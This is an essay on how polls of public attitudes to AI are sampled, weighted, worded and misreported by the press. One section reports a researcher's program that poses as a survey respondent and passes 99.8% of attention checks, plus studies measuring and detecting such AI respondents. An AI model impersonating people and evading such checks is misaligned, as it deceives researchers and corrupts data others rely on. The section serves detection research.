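Researchers correct an unbalanced sample by *weighting*, or counting some people's answers more than others'. If women are half of the population but only a quarter of the sample, each woman's answer counts as two answers and each man's as two-thirds of one. This works well if the women who answered have similar opinions to the women who did not.

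Weighting can fail to make a forum's readers representative of the public. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), 5,975 people took that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, and only 7.4% of them viewed Donald Trump favourably, shortly after he had won a presidential election. Suppose a researcher weighted the sample to match a country where half of the people view him favourably. About 440 respondents would then represent half of the country, and each would count about 12 times as much as any other respondent. But they all chose to read Astral Codex Ten, so there is little reason to expect them to feel the same about AI as Trump's other supporters.

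Uneven weights also make a sample less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few people. After this weighting, the 5,975 readers would give about as much precision as 1,640 equally weighted ones.

*AI Principles* (2026) followed normal practice. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters from web panels in February 2026 and weighted them by gender, race, education, birth year, 2024 presidential vote and whether they had passed attention checks. Its stated margin of error is 4.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 435 people. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of 3.1 points.

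None of these weights accounts for interest in technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center weights its AI survey by similar traits, including age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and region. Its advantage over an opt-in poll therefore comes from random sampling rather than better weighting, because a random sample leaves less for the weights to correct.

### Why a huge sample can be badly wrong

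Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that remains when a sample's average differs from the population's:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the population, n is the number who answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people differ. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's opinion and whether they answered. If people on both sides are equally likely to answer, ρ is zero and so is the error. The formula assumes only that people report their opinions truthfully.

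Suppose 100,000 volunteers among 260 million American adults answer a yes-or-no question about AI, and the whole population is evenly split.

- The population term is √((260,000,000 − 100,000)/100,000), or about 51.
- For an evenly split yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5.
- With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 51 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

The poll is off by about 13 percentage points, so it shows 63% on one side when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of about 15 people would have a typical error of the same size. Yet treating the volunteers as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.3 points.

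Because so few people answered, a correlation of 0.005 reflects a large imbalance between the two sides. About 4.8 in every 10,000 people on one side took part, compared with 2.9 in every 10,000 on the other, so the first side was 1.7 times as likely to answer. A poll about AI on a forum where people worry about AI could easily be more unbalanced.

The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of the 2016 election result with a large election survey, which YouGov ran mostly with opt-in panels. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and reporting this in the survey. With the same correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400. Most questions about AI have no official count to check answers against, so the correlation for them is unknown. Researchers can't estimate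 it from the sample alone, because the sample includes only people who answered.

Collecting more volunteers in the same way would not correct the bias. If one side remains 1.7 times as likely to answer, a poll of a million volunteers will still be wrong by about 13 percentage points, while its apparent margin of error shrinks to 0.1 percentage points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

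Random selection works because it keeps the correlation extremely small, typically around 0.00006 in a population of 260 million. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough from a pot of any size if someone has stirred it. Refusals weaken this protection. If enthusiasts were 1.7 times as likely as critics to accept an invitation, a random draw would produce the same 13-point error. It therefore matters that people join Pew's panel for surveys in general and not for a survey about AI.

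### What forum surveys show about AI

Forum surveys about AI often ask for the probability of a disaster. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed its participants and published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100.

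AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, later updated) lists two national polls from 2023 that produced different estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. The polling firm Public First asked 2,052 people about the risk of extinction from advanced AI in the next hundred years and offered six answers. The median was 1%, the third-lowest option.

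The two polls of the public thus differ from each other more than the Rethink Priorities poll differs from the survey of AI safety leaders. The comparison is loose because the questions are not identical, and the leaders' question also covered loss of power. Still, neither "25% against 15%" nor "25% against 1%" is a reliable measure of the gap between insiders and everyone else.

These questions also measure only concern, so a community with a high median estimate of the probability of disaster may still include many people like Denise, who expect AI to cure most diseases unless it kills everyone.

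Commenters on the leaders' survey objected that the organisers had selected people with shared beliefs, so agreement among them was unsurprising. They also suspected that memos circulated for the meeting had influenced the answers. One reply was that many participants had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, which addresses only the second objection.

Invited people can also select themselves by choosing whether to respond. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that 44 of about 117 people invited to a 2021 survey responded, and cautions that people's views may have affected whether they responded. If half of those 44 held some opinion, between 19% and 81% of all 117 could hold it, depending on what the other 73 thought.

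Trends in forum surveys are hard to interpret. *2022 Survey Results* reports that LessWrong's survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. A change in average opinion between those years could mean that readers changed their minds or that different readers answered. About 48% of the 2022 respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, so any agreement between the two surveys is partly due to the same people answering both.

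### What forum polls are good for

A forum poll is a reasonable way to describe the forum, and it can correct members' false impressions of each other. Comments on Astral Codex Ten had led Alexander to think his readers wanted very tough punishments for crime, but in the survey 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists expected their community to have a favourable view of longtermism, the idea that improving the far future should be a priority. Their own views were much more evenly divided and leaned slightly against it.

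Polls can also locate disagreements. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to answer questions that a panel of 14 researchers had already answered. The planned comparison will show where these readers and researchers differ, which is useful for choosing what to debate even if neither group represents the public.

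Forums are also useful for trying out questions. One could host the missing split ballot that compares Pew's question with separate ratings of hope and worry, since the two halves would be comparable even though the readers are not typical of the public. With nearly 6,000 respondents, as in the Astral Codex Ten survey, a difference of about three points would be larger than chance usually produces. The effect might differ in size among the public, because Schuman and Presser found that a middle answer attracts mainly people with weak feelings, and a forum where many people care about AI probably has fewer of them.

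Some forum surveys also have better data than national polls for counting mixed feelings, because readers can cross-tabulate the individual answers. Alexander lets readers download the answers of about 5,500 respondents, with some questions removed or simplified to protect their privacy.

The effective altruist surveys also illustrate the difference between separate ratings and a single choice. Respondents rated the promise of several causes separately, so they could call all of them "very promising", even though, according to the discussion of the results, they could not have called every one a top priority.

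### People who answer without reading

Some members of opt-in panels give false answers, a problem that weighting is poorly suited to fix. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts how a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov made international news by finding that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew put the same statement to its random panel a month later, and 3% of the same age group agreed, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). Pew also repeated the poll's question on abortion and found that 23% of young adults wanted it to be always or mostly illegal, compared with 48% in the opt-in poll.

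Pew attributes such gaps to "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys to collect the reward and may claim to be young or Hispanic to qualify for more surveys. In a 2022 experiment, it asked members of opt-in panels whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no one has. Twelve percent of those who said they were under 30 answered yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic.

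Many of these respondents are probably people, even when they look like automated programs. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys. Some live outside the country being surveyed and know little English. They tend to answer yes more often than no.

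According to Kennedy, opt-in polls can match random samples when measuring the opinion of all adults on a broad question, such as approval of the president. They do worst on young adults and on rare attitudes or behaviour. An opt-in poll may therefore be adequate for showing which way Americans lean on AI, but much less reliable for showing that young adults are unusually torn about it.

### AI programs as respondents

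Since 2025, researchers have also worried that AI programs could take surveys in place of people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers questions as an invented person would. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the program passed 99.8% of the attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

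This proved that an AI program can complete a survey undetected, but it did not show that many programs do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's device and behaviour over time. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

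The first estimates of the prevalence of such programs differ, partly because researchers use different tests. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest and that outsiders cannot examine its detection tool.

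The most informative estimate so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often real people fail them. Some tests were useless because many people failed them too, so the researchers kept the five that best separated people from AI programs. They then surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms.

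| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
| --- | --- |
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk sample | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate is close enough to the in-person rate that chance could explain the difference. At the other end of the table, two in five responses were suspect. Some of these may have come from people pasting in text, which can also fail the tests. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone gave it to a chatbot, but it is a warning for researchers who ask people to describe their hopes and fears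 in their own words.

Zhang and colleagues also found that suspect responses can change a survey's result. They asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed a test and 1.04 among the others. The gap may be smaller on other questions, since people who use AI to cheat on surveys are likely to find it acceptable. Suspect responses are still a problem in surveys about AI, because the people most willing to let a chatbot answer for them probably like AI more than average.

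Automated answers might also enlarge the middle group. Kennedy reports that when researchers use AI to predict public opinion, the predictions understate how much people disagree. If answers from programs posing as respondents also understate disagreement, a panel with many of them would appear more moderate than the public.

### Who is missing when researchers count ambivalent people

Meng's correlation is different for every question, so a sample can be accurate about the balance between hope and worry and still be wrong about how many people feel both. The table shows who would answer under two assumptions, in a population with equal numbers of Karls, Ruths, Denises and Owens.

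| | Karl (hopeful) | Ruth (worried) | Denise (both) | Owen (neither) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole population | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sample if one-sided people are twice as likely to answer | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Sample if anyone with strong feelings is twice as likely to answer | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |

The first assumption makes ambivalence look rarer than it is, and the second makes it look more common. A researcher who checked only the balance between Karl and Ruth would miss both errors, because the two stay level in every row. Weighting by age or education would correct the errors only if ambivalence closely followed those traits.

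There is little direct evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth for AI. Ambivalent people tend to put off decisions, which suggests that they might also put off answering an optional poll. Consistent with this, Alexander's commenters, who argued in public, sounded more one-sided than the readers who answered his survey. However, that example concerns crime, and Alexander suggests that part of the difference may have arisen because commenters were defending a second-best policy when they thought the best one was impractical. Self-selection probably favours one-sided people most where answering takes effort or is public, and least in a paid panel.

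Careless respondents have a more predictable effect on surveys that use agree-or-disagree statements, because anyone who agrees with everything counts as ambivalent. The Holocaust example suggests how common such respondents can be. If 3% of young adults really agreed with the statement and bogus respondents always did, about 17.5% of the supposed young adults in the opt-in poll must have been bogus for the total to reach 20%. If 15% of the genuine respondents in a sample like that agreed with both statements about AI, 30% of the whole sample would count as ambivalent.

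This is close to a worst case, because it involves one age group in one poll. But if only 5% of a sample agreed with everything, the 15% would still rise to 19%. A bipolar question gives these respondents nothing to agree with, so they may pick the first answer, the middle one or any other.

Screening can remove many of them, but researchers have to choose the screening questions carefully. If they treat calling AI both very beneficial and very dangerous as a contradiction, they will discard the ambivalent people they are trying to count. A question about submarine licences is safer because a truthful answer has nothing to do with AI.

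### How sampling error compares with wording error

The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only random variation in who is sampled. For Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, it is about 1.8 percentage points. Differences in results between questions are often ten times as large.

| Comparison | Results |
| --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned (Pew), or at least somewhat enthusiastic (Morning Consult), summer 2023 | 10% and 41% |
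| "Equally concerned and excited" (Pew), or "neutral" (AI Policy Institute and YouGov), summer 2023 | 36% and 16% |
| AI is a good thing, or has a positive impact on the world (Civiqs), August 2025 | 35% and 18% |

AI Impacts lists the Morning Consult and AI Policy Institute polls, both of which were online. The AI Policy Institute poll covered only voters and came from a group that campaigns for caution about AI, so differences between the samples may account for part of the first two gaps. The gap in Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) is easier to interpret because both questions went to the same online panel. Its respondents were about half as likely to give a positive answer about AI's impact on the world as about AI in general.

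Morning Consult also asked about concern separately, and 66% were at least somewhat concerned. Since the 41% who were at least somewhat enthusiastic came from the same poll, at least 7% were both. Civiqs asked whether people trust AI to be helpful (33% did) and to be safe (19% did), so at least 14% trusted it to be helpful without trusting it to be safe. A single overall question could not have produced either the 7% or the 14%, however good the sample.

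Random selection does not remove such gaps, since the positive shares in the five random-sample polls that Roser compares differ just as widely. Quadrupling Pew's sample would reduce its margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.9, but the middle answer would be just as ambiguous.

Asking a second question would help more. Even if Pew asked only a random half of the same sample to rate benefits and risks separately, it could estimate the share who rate both as high to within about two percentage points.

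## How policymakers, companies and the press read the polls

Most people never see a poll's questionnaire and learn what the public thinks of AI from a headline or speech. Whoever writes the headline or speech has to choose a few figures and describe them in ordinary words. Some of these descriptions claim more than the survey question supports, while others sound exaggerated but are consistent with its wording.

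Pew's February 2026 survey is a good test of how the press reads polls because many outlets covered it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of respondents saw AI's impact on society as negative, 16% saw it as positive, 31% saw it as equally positive and negative, and 13% were not sure.

### Leaving out the middle answer

In *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, an article for the technology news site Futurism, Landymore took these results as further evidence that Americans are coming to "overwhelmingly loathe AI". He gives the 16% and the 40% correctly but mentions neither the 31% nor the 13%. These results do not show that Americans overwhelmingly loathe AI, because 40% is not a majority and Pew asked for a prediction about society, and people can expect AI to do harm without loathing it.

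The news site Semafor reported from Gallup's May 2026 poll that nearly four in ten Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Both figures are correct, but Semafor left out the 52% who said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. A reader who sees only the reported figures might assume that the other six in ten think AI does more good than harm, when only 9% do. Omitting the middle answer can therefore make the public look friendlier to AI than it is.

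Pollsters themselves sometimes leave out the mixed answers. In a chart of the February results by age, Gottfried and colleagues show the negative, positive and "not sure" answers, and explain in a note that the 23% to 32% who answered "equally" are not shown. A journalist in a hurry will probably copy the chart, though a careful reader can work out roughly what is missing. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative impact on society, 14% expected a positive one and 8% were not sure, which leaves about 30%.

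Including the middle answer takes only a few words. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited, about one in ten are more excited, and a third feel both equally. Its closing claim that Americans are warier of AI than ever is less well supported. Americans were about as wary in 2023 as in 2026 on Pew's question about concern and excitement, although the share who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026.

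Another shortcut is to drop the comparison from the answer. Second Raven, while criticising how others cite polls, writes that 50% of Pew's respondents in 2025 said they were concerned and only 10% excited. Pew's answer options were comparative, so the 10% excludes people who were excited but even more concerned.

Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) compares AI to a candidate for office who is losing in a landslide. The comparison is partly right. Elections have no middle answer, so the fairest comparison is with a poll that makes people choose. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, a margin that would be a landslide in a modern presidential election. But 50% said AI is good for them personally, and 49% said it is bad.

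The word "hate" has less support. The closest measure is a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, described in The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026). The share who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful from 27% to 18%. Goodwill fell steeply, but more than two-thirds of the group Axios singles out did not say they were angry.

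### Reading "both" as "neither"

Some outlets include the middle answer but misdescribe it. Ropek (2026) wrote in the TechCrunch news article *Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact* that most Americans have "neutral to negative views" of AI. Mugglehead's *A measly 16% of Americans think artificial intelligence will benefit society* reports the positive and negative shares and says the rest "sit on the fence or offer no view".

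"Offer no view" fairly describes the 13% who were not sure. Among the other 31%, "neutral" is wrong for people like Denise but may fit people like Owen.

Ropek's phrase also counts the middle with one side. Adding the 31% in the middle to the negative answers gives 71% with "neutral to negative" views, but adding it to the positive answers gives 47% with "neutral to positive" views. Both sums are correct, but an outlet that prints only the first makes the public look gloomier than one that prints only the second.

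Good Faith Media reported the same survey under the headline *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The headline is accurate, but "mixed views" could mean ambivalence, with many individuals seeing both sides, or disagreement among Americans. Pew's results show both.

The opposite mistake is to read a neutral answer as a mixed one. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a Brookings Institution article, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) argue that mixed views often outweigh simple pessimism or optimism. One of their examples is a British survey in which, as they describe it, 58% thought AI's impacts would be neutral. But someone who expects no net effect may have no strong hopes or fears. The article's other two examples are better evidence of mixed views, because those respondents chose equal harm and good or equal risks and benefits.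 Even these answers don't support the article's suggestion that people have "significant" reservations, because respondents could think the two sides are equal but small.

### Treating use as approval

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review tried to explain why AI is both unpopular and widely used. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the article, the magazine concluded that many people dislike AI and yet many cannot get enough of it. The evidence for the second claim was that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users and that half of US adults use a chatbot.

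Pew's question about chatbot use covers only whether and how often people use them. A quarter of adults do so daily and another quarter several times a week or less, which hardly suggests great eagerness. Opinions of the effects are also lukewarm. Only 8% of all adults said chatbots help their happiness, while 36% said they neither help nor hurt it. People may use chatbots to get something done rather than because they enjoy them. Landymore points out that some employers require it. That can't be the whole explanation, since 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 25% use them for fun.

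A chief executive who judges AI's popularity by how many people use it may well find the polls puzzling. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, reports that many leaders of AI companies can't quite understand why so many Americans dislike their products.

MIT Technology Review also thought it unlikely that the users and the critics are two separate groups. Pew's totals for all adults can't confirm this. 49% use chatbots and 40% expect AI to be bad for society, which adds up to less than 100%, so the two groups need not overlap. Among adults under 30, however, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect a negative impact, so at least 14% must do both. Among all adults, 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least 20%, or about two in five chatbot users, must both use chatbots and expect this. In Annenberg's first wave, about a third of the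 heaviest users of AI expected it to be bad for the country.

Polling trends suggest that people's use of AI is not a good guide to whether they approve of it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% to 64%.

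*Media Monitor* reports that countries with higher AI adoption tend to have more negative views of AI, and that richer countries are more pessimistic. This does not show that using AI turns people against it, because a pattern across countries need not hold for the people within them. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, those who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than those who never used it.

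Landymore wonders whether the industry will have enough customers if no one likes AI years from now. But dislike doesn't reliably predict that people will stop using something. MIT Technology Review noted that billions of people joined social media despite a growing backlash.

### Treating worry as a wish to stop AI

Another Futurism headline, *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026), goes beyond dislike to wanting AI gone. The article covers polling from the summer of 2026. According to its summary, Americans have become more familiar with AI while negative sentiment about it and its data centres has grown. These two trends in the same population don't show that the people who learned more about AI are the ones who became more negative about it. Negative sentiment also isn't the same as wanting AI gone, and the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33%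 to 49% in the two years before the article.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern that month, with far more people concerned about human survival than wanting companies to stop developing powerful systems.

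The clearest misreading is of a 2024 Pew question about regulating AI. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026), written for the polling site RealClearPolling, reported that 58% of people said the government had "not gone far enough" and 21% that it had "gone too far". *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pew had asked which worried people more, that the government *will* not go far enough or that it *will* go too far. Someone who was content with the rules in 2024 could still fear that Congress would fail to keep up, so the 58% can't be read as a judgment of what the government had already done.

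His mistake mattered little, because pollsters who did ask about the government's record got an even more lopsided answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, while 13% thought it was doing enough.

Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported in its headline that voters say "go slow" on AI. Eight in ten had preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten had preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Careful is not the same as slow, but the headline is reasonable because "rapid" was the only alternative offered. However, the question attaches a reason to each answer, so a voter who wants fast progress for the sake of medicine, and doesn't care about China, has no good choice.

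### Comparing answers to different questions

The Next Web article mentioned above describes a gulf between AI experts and the public, but it compares answers to different questions. It reports that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, which is a feeling, and that 56% of experts expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States, which is a prediction. McClain and colleagues had asked both groups both questions in 2024, so the article could have compared the two groups' answers to the same question.

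| Comparison | Public | Experts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned, both groups | 11% | 47% | 36 points |
| Positive impact on the US over 20 years, both groups | 17% | 56% | 39 points |
| The Next Web: public excited, experts positive | 10% | 56% | 46 points |

The gap is real, but the mismatched figures overstate it by seven to ten points. Its size also depends on who counts as an expert. Pew surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and did not weight their answers. Overall, 56% of these experts expected a positive impact, but the share was 63% among men and 36% among women, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

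In the same survey, only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, which leaves 38% who were equally concerned and excited or did not answer. Among the public, 38% also answered "equally". Neither The Next Web nor the Pew summary highlights this result. Experts on AI have presumably thought about it, so few of them can be as indifferent as Owen. At least among experts, the middle answer probably does indicate mixed feelings.

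Experts and the public also agree on a good deal. About 55% of each want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and around two-thirds of each are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI. In medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a benefit. The Next Web cited this example when it claimed that expert and public opinion "point in opposite directions" across nearly every dimension, but the claim is too strong even here, because the public's lower figure doesn't amount to opposition.

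Second Raven fairly criticizes journalists and policymakers for citing Ipsos and Pew as if they had measured the same thing. But it then reports that 42% of Ipsos respondents said AI's benefits outweigh the costs and 41% "said the reverse". The 41% had only disagreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and a person who thinks the two are equal should also disagree.

Late in 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a study of more than 5,000 people and concluded that concerns dominate public perceptions of AI. That conclusion, which reflects what people associate with AI, became the headline of Trendall (2024), *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*. When asked about AI's impact, about four in ten people expected it to be positive and three in ten negative. Both results are accurate and appear in the article,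 but people who read only the headline would not guess that more respondents expected a positive impact than a negative one. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible, avoided choosing between the two results by calling public opinion "complex and context-dependent".

### What people want done

Opinion is somewhat steadier when pollsters ask about the speed of AI development than when they ask about feelings. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In Pew's February survey, 63% said "too quickly", and about 60% did in a Fox News poll that Bevan describes. A May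 poll by The Economist and YouGov found a higher share, more than 70%, according to a Ukrainian news article (Syzov, 2026, *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*).

Offering a "not sure" answer seems to have little effect on the share of people who say the pace is too fast. When Pew offered one, 16% chose it, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone gave one of the three substantive answers. "About right" was eight points higher than in Pew's poll and "too slow" was six points higher, but "too fast" was only one point higher. The comparison is rough because the polls were seven months apart.

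Many people who think AI is advancing too quickly do not expect it to be bad for society. In Pew's survey, 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 40% expected it to be bad for society, so at least 23% held the first view without the second. That is more than a third of those who thought AI was advancing too quickly.

AP-NORC also asked people to rate separately how important various aims should be for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, about as many gave that rating to protecting workers, and about half gave it to promoting innovation. At least 30% of adults must therefore have rated both human control and innovation that highly. The Fox News question made voters choose between care and speed, so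 it could not have identified these people, who resemble Denise more closely than any other group in the policy polls.

Americans want the government to act on AI but don't trust it to do so well. Pew found that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Gallup found that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise finds that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do so.

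### Whether people with mixed views want something different

A poll that grouped ambivalent people together with worried people would do less harm if both wanted the same policies. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a February and March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which compared people's expectations of AI with their views on regulation.

| Expected impact of AI on the US | Share of adults | Say the government has done too little |
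| --- | --- | --- |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |
| All adults | 100% | 65% |

The middle group falls between the two ends, as one would expect if attitudes to AI lie on a single line, and most of its members also agree with the pessimists. Even among the most optimistic, 43% thought the government had done too little and 53% about the right amount, so hardly any thought it had done too much. A politician who relied on Annenberg's single scale would judge public opinion roughly correctly on the broad question of whether to regulate more.

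A politician who looked only at the pessimists would miss at least two-fifths of the demand for AI regulation. Of the 65% of respondents who want more regulation, people with very negative expectations account for about 18 percentage points. People who chose the middle answer account for another 18, because they are a larger group. Even if everyone with a "somewhat negative" view wanted more regulation, pessimists would account for only about 38 of the 65 points. The rest comes from people who do not expect AI to be bad for the country.

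The 57% may also be an average of two groups with different views. Suppose half of the middle group were like Denise and half like Owen. If 80% of people like Denise and 34% of people like Owen thought the government had done too little, the average would be 57%, and ambivalent people would be almost as keen on regulation as the most pessimistic. If the figure were 57% in both groups, ambivalence would make no difference. Annenberg's results fit either case. To find out which is right, researchers would need to compare people's separate ratings of benefit and risk with their answers to a question on regulation. Pew could do this for the 15% who rate both as high.

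The answer "too little" also doesn't specify what people want more of. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues cite a study by Busemeyer and Tober (2023) of 24 mostly rich countries, in which people who worried about automation were more likely to support compensation, such as unemployment benefits, but no more likely to support education and retraining. A person who fears for her job and also expects to benefit from AI might care more about retraining, but the study didn't measure expected benefits.

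Worry about AI is clearly linked to support for restricting it. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that more Americans want government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it, and that people who expect AI to reduce jobs are more likely to want restrictions. Most Americans in that poll also said they use AI for something, so unless the users and the supporters of restriction are almost entirely separate groups, some people want limits on a technology they find useful.

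### How well politicians judge the public

Politicians do not learn about public opinion only from polls, and their impressions can be badly wrong. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 American politicians, mostly at state level, estimated their constituents' support for various policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates from opinion surveys. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years.

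The same could happen with AI if the people who write to their representatives are unusually hopeful or unusually worried. Legislators would hear from many people like Karl and Ruth and few like Denise. This is a guess, and it could be wrong if people with both strong hopes and strong worries write too. Dreksler and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on climate change, which has compared actual support for action with how much support people think there is.

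Such a study would have to choose its benchmark carefully. A legislator who guessed that 55% of Americans have a negative view of AI would be nearly right by the ABC News poll but 16 points too high by Gallup's, because the two polls word the question differently. The pace of AI would make a better test, because the share who think it is moving too fast varies less between pollsters than the share with a negative view.

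*Media Monitor* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% would oppose an AI data centre in their area, while Annenberg found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, 70% were opposed, which is close to Gallup's figure. Syzov, citing a report by Axios, writes that the committee that campaigns for Republican Senate candidates sent leading AI companies a memo in August 2026 warning that data centres were hurting the party's chances in Ohio. The memo's concern about data centres is narrower than the claim that "Americans hate AI", and the polls support it better.

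### Mixed views or a negative balance

Advisers disagree about which finding leaders most need to know about. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues accept that the American and British publics are more concerned than optimistic about AI, but they think policymakers should consider people who both see its potential and have reservations. In a longer review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues also describe sentiment as mixed, with expectations that may lean somewhat towards concern, and urge caution in using polls to make decisions.

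Roser gives more weight to the negative balance, which he found in all five surveys he compared. There is a practical argument for this, because a company or government that would rather change nothing can use the word "mixed" to justify inaction. Most people with mixed views do want something to change, including the middle group in Annenberg's survey.

Others doubt that negative answers matter much politically. A commentator quoted in *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted that AI ranked only 29th among the issues Americans considered important. He argued that Americans had disliked social media for ten years without any meaningful political action. The questions about hope and worry can't answer this objection, because people can feel strongly about something that won't affect their vote. But the post dates from May 2026, and by October,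 Ortutay and Sanders were reporting that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, and MIT Technology Review counted more than 2,100 AI bills in the states.

Both readings of the polls support more regulation of AI, since majorities of both the most pessimistic people and the middle group say the government has done too little. The readings differ in what they imply policymakers should regulate. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, 19% for the economy and 14% for household utility costs. A law that slowed every use of AI equally would fit the negative balance of opinion, but it would also hold back medical research, the one use that most people expect to do good.
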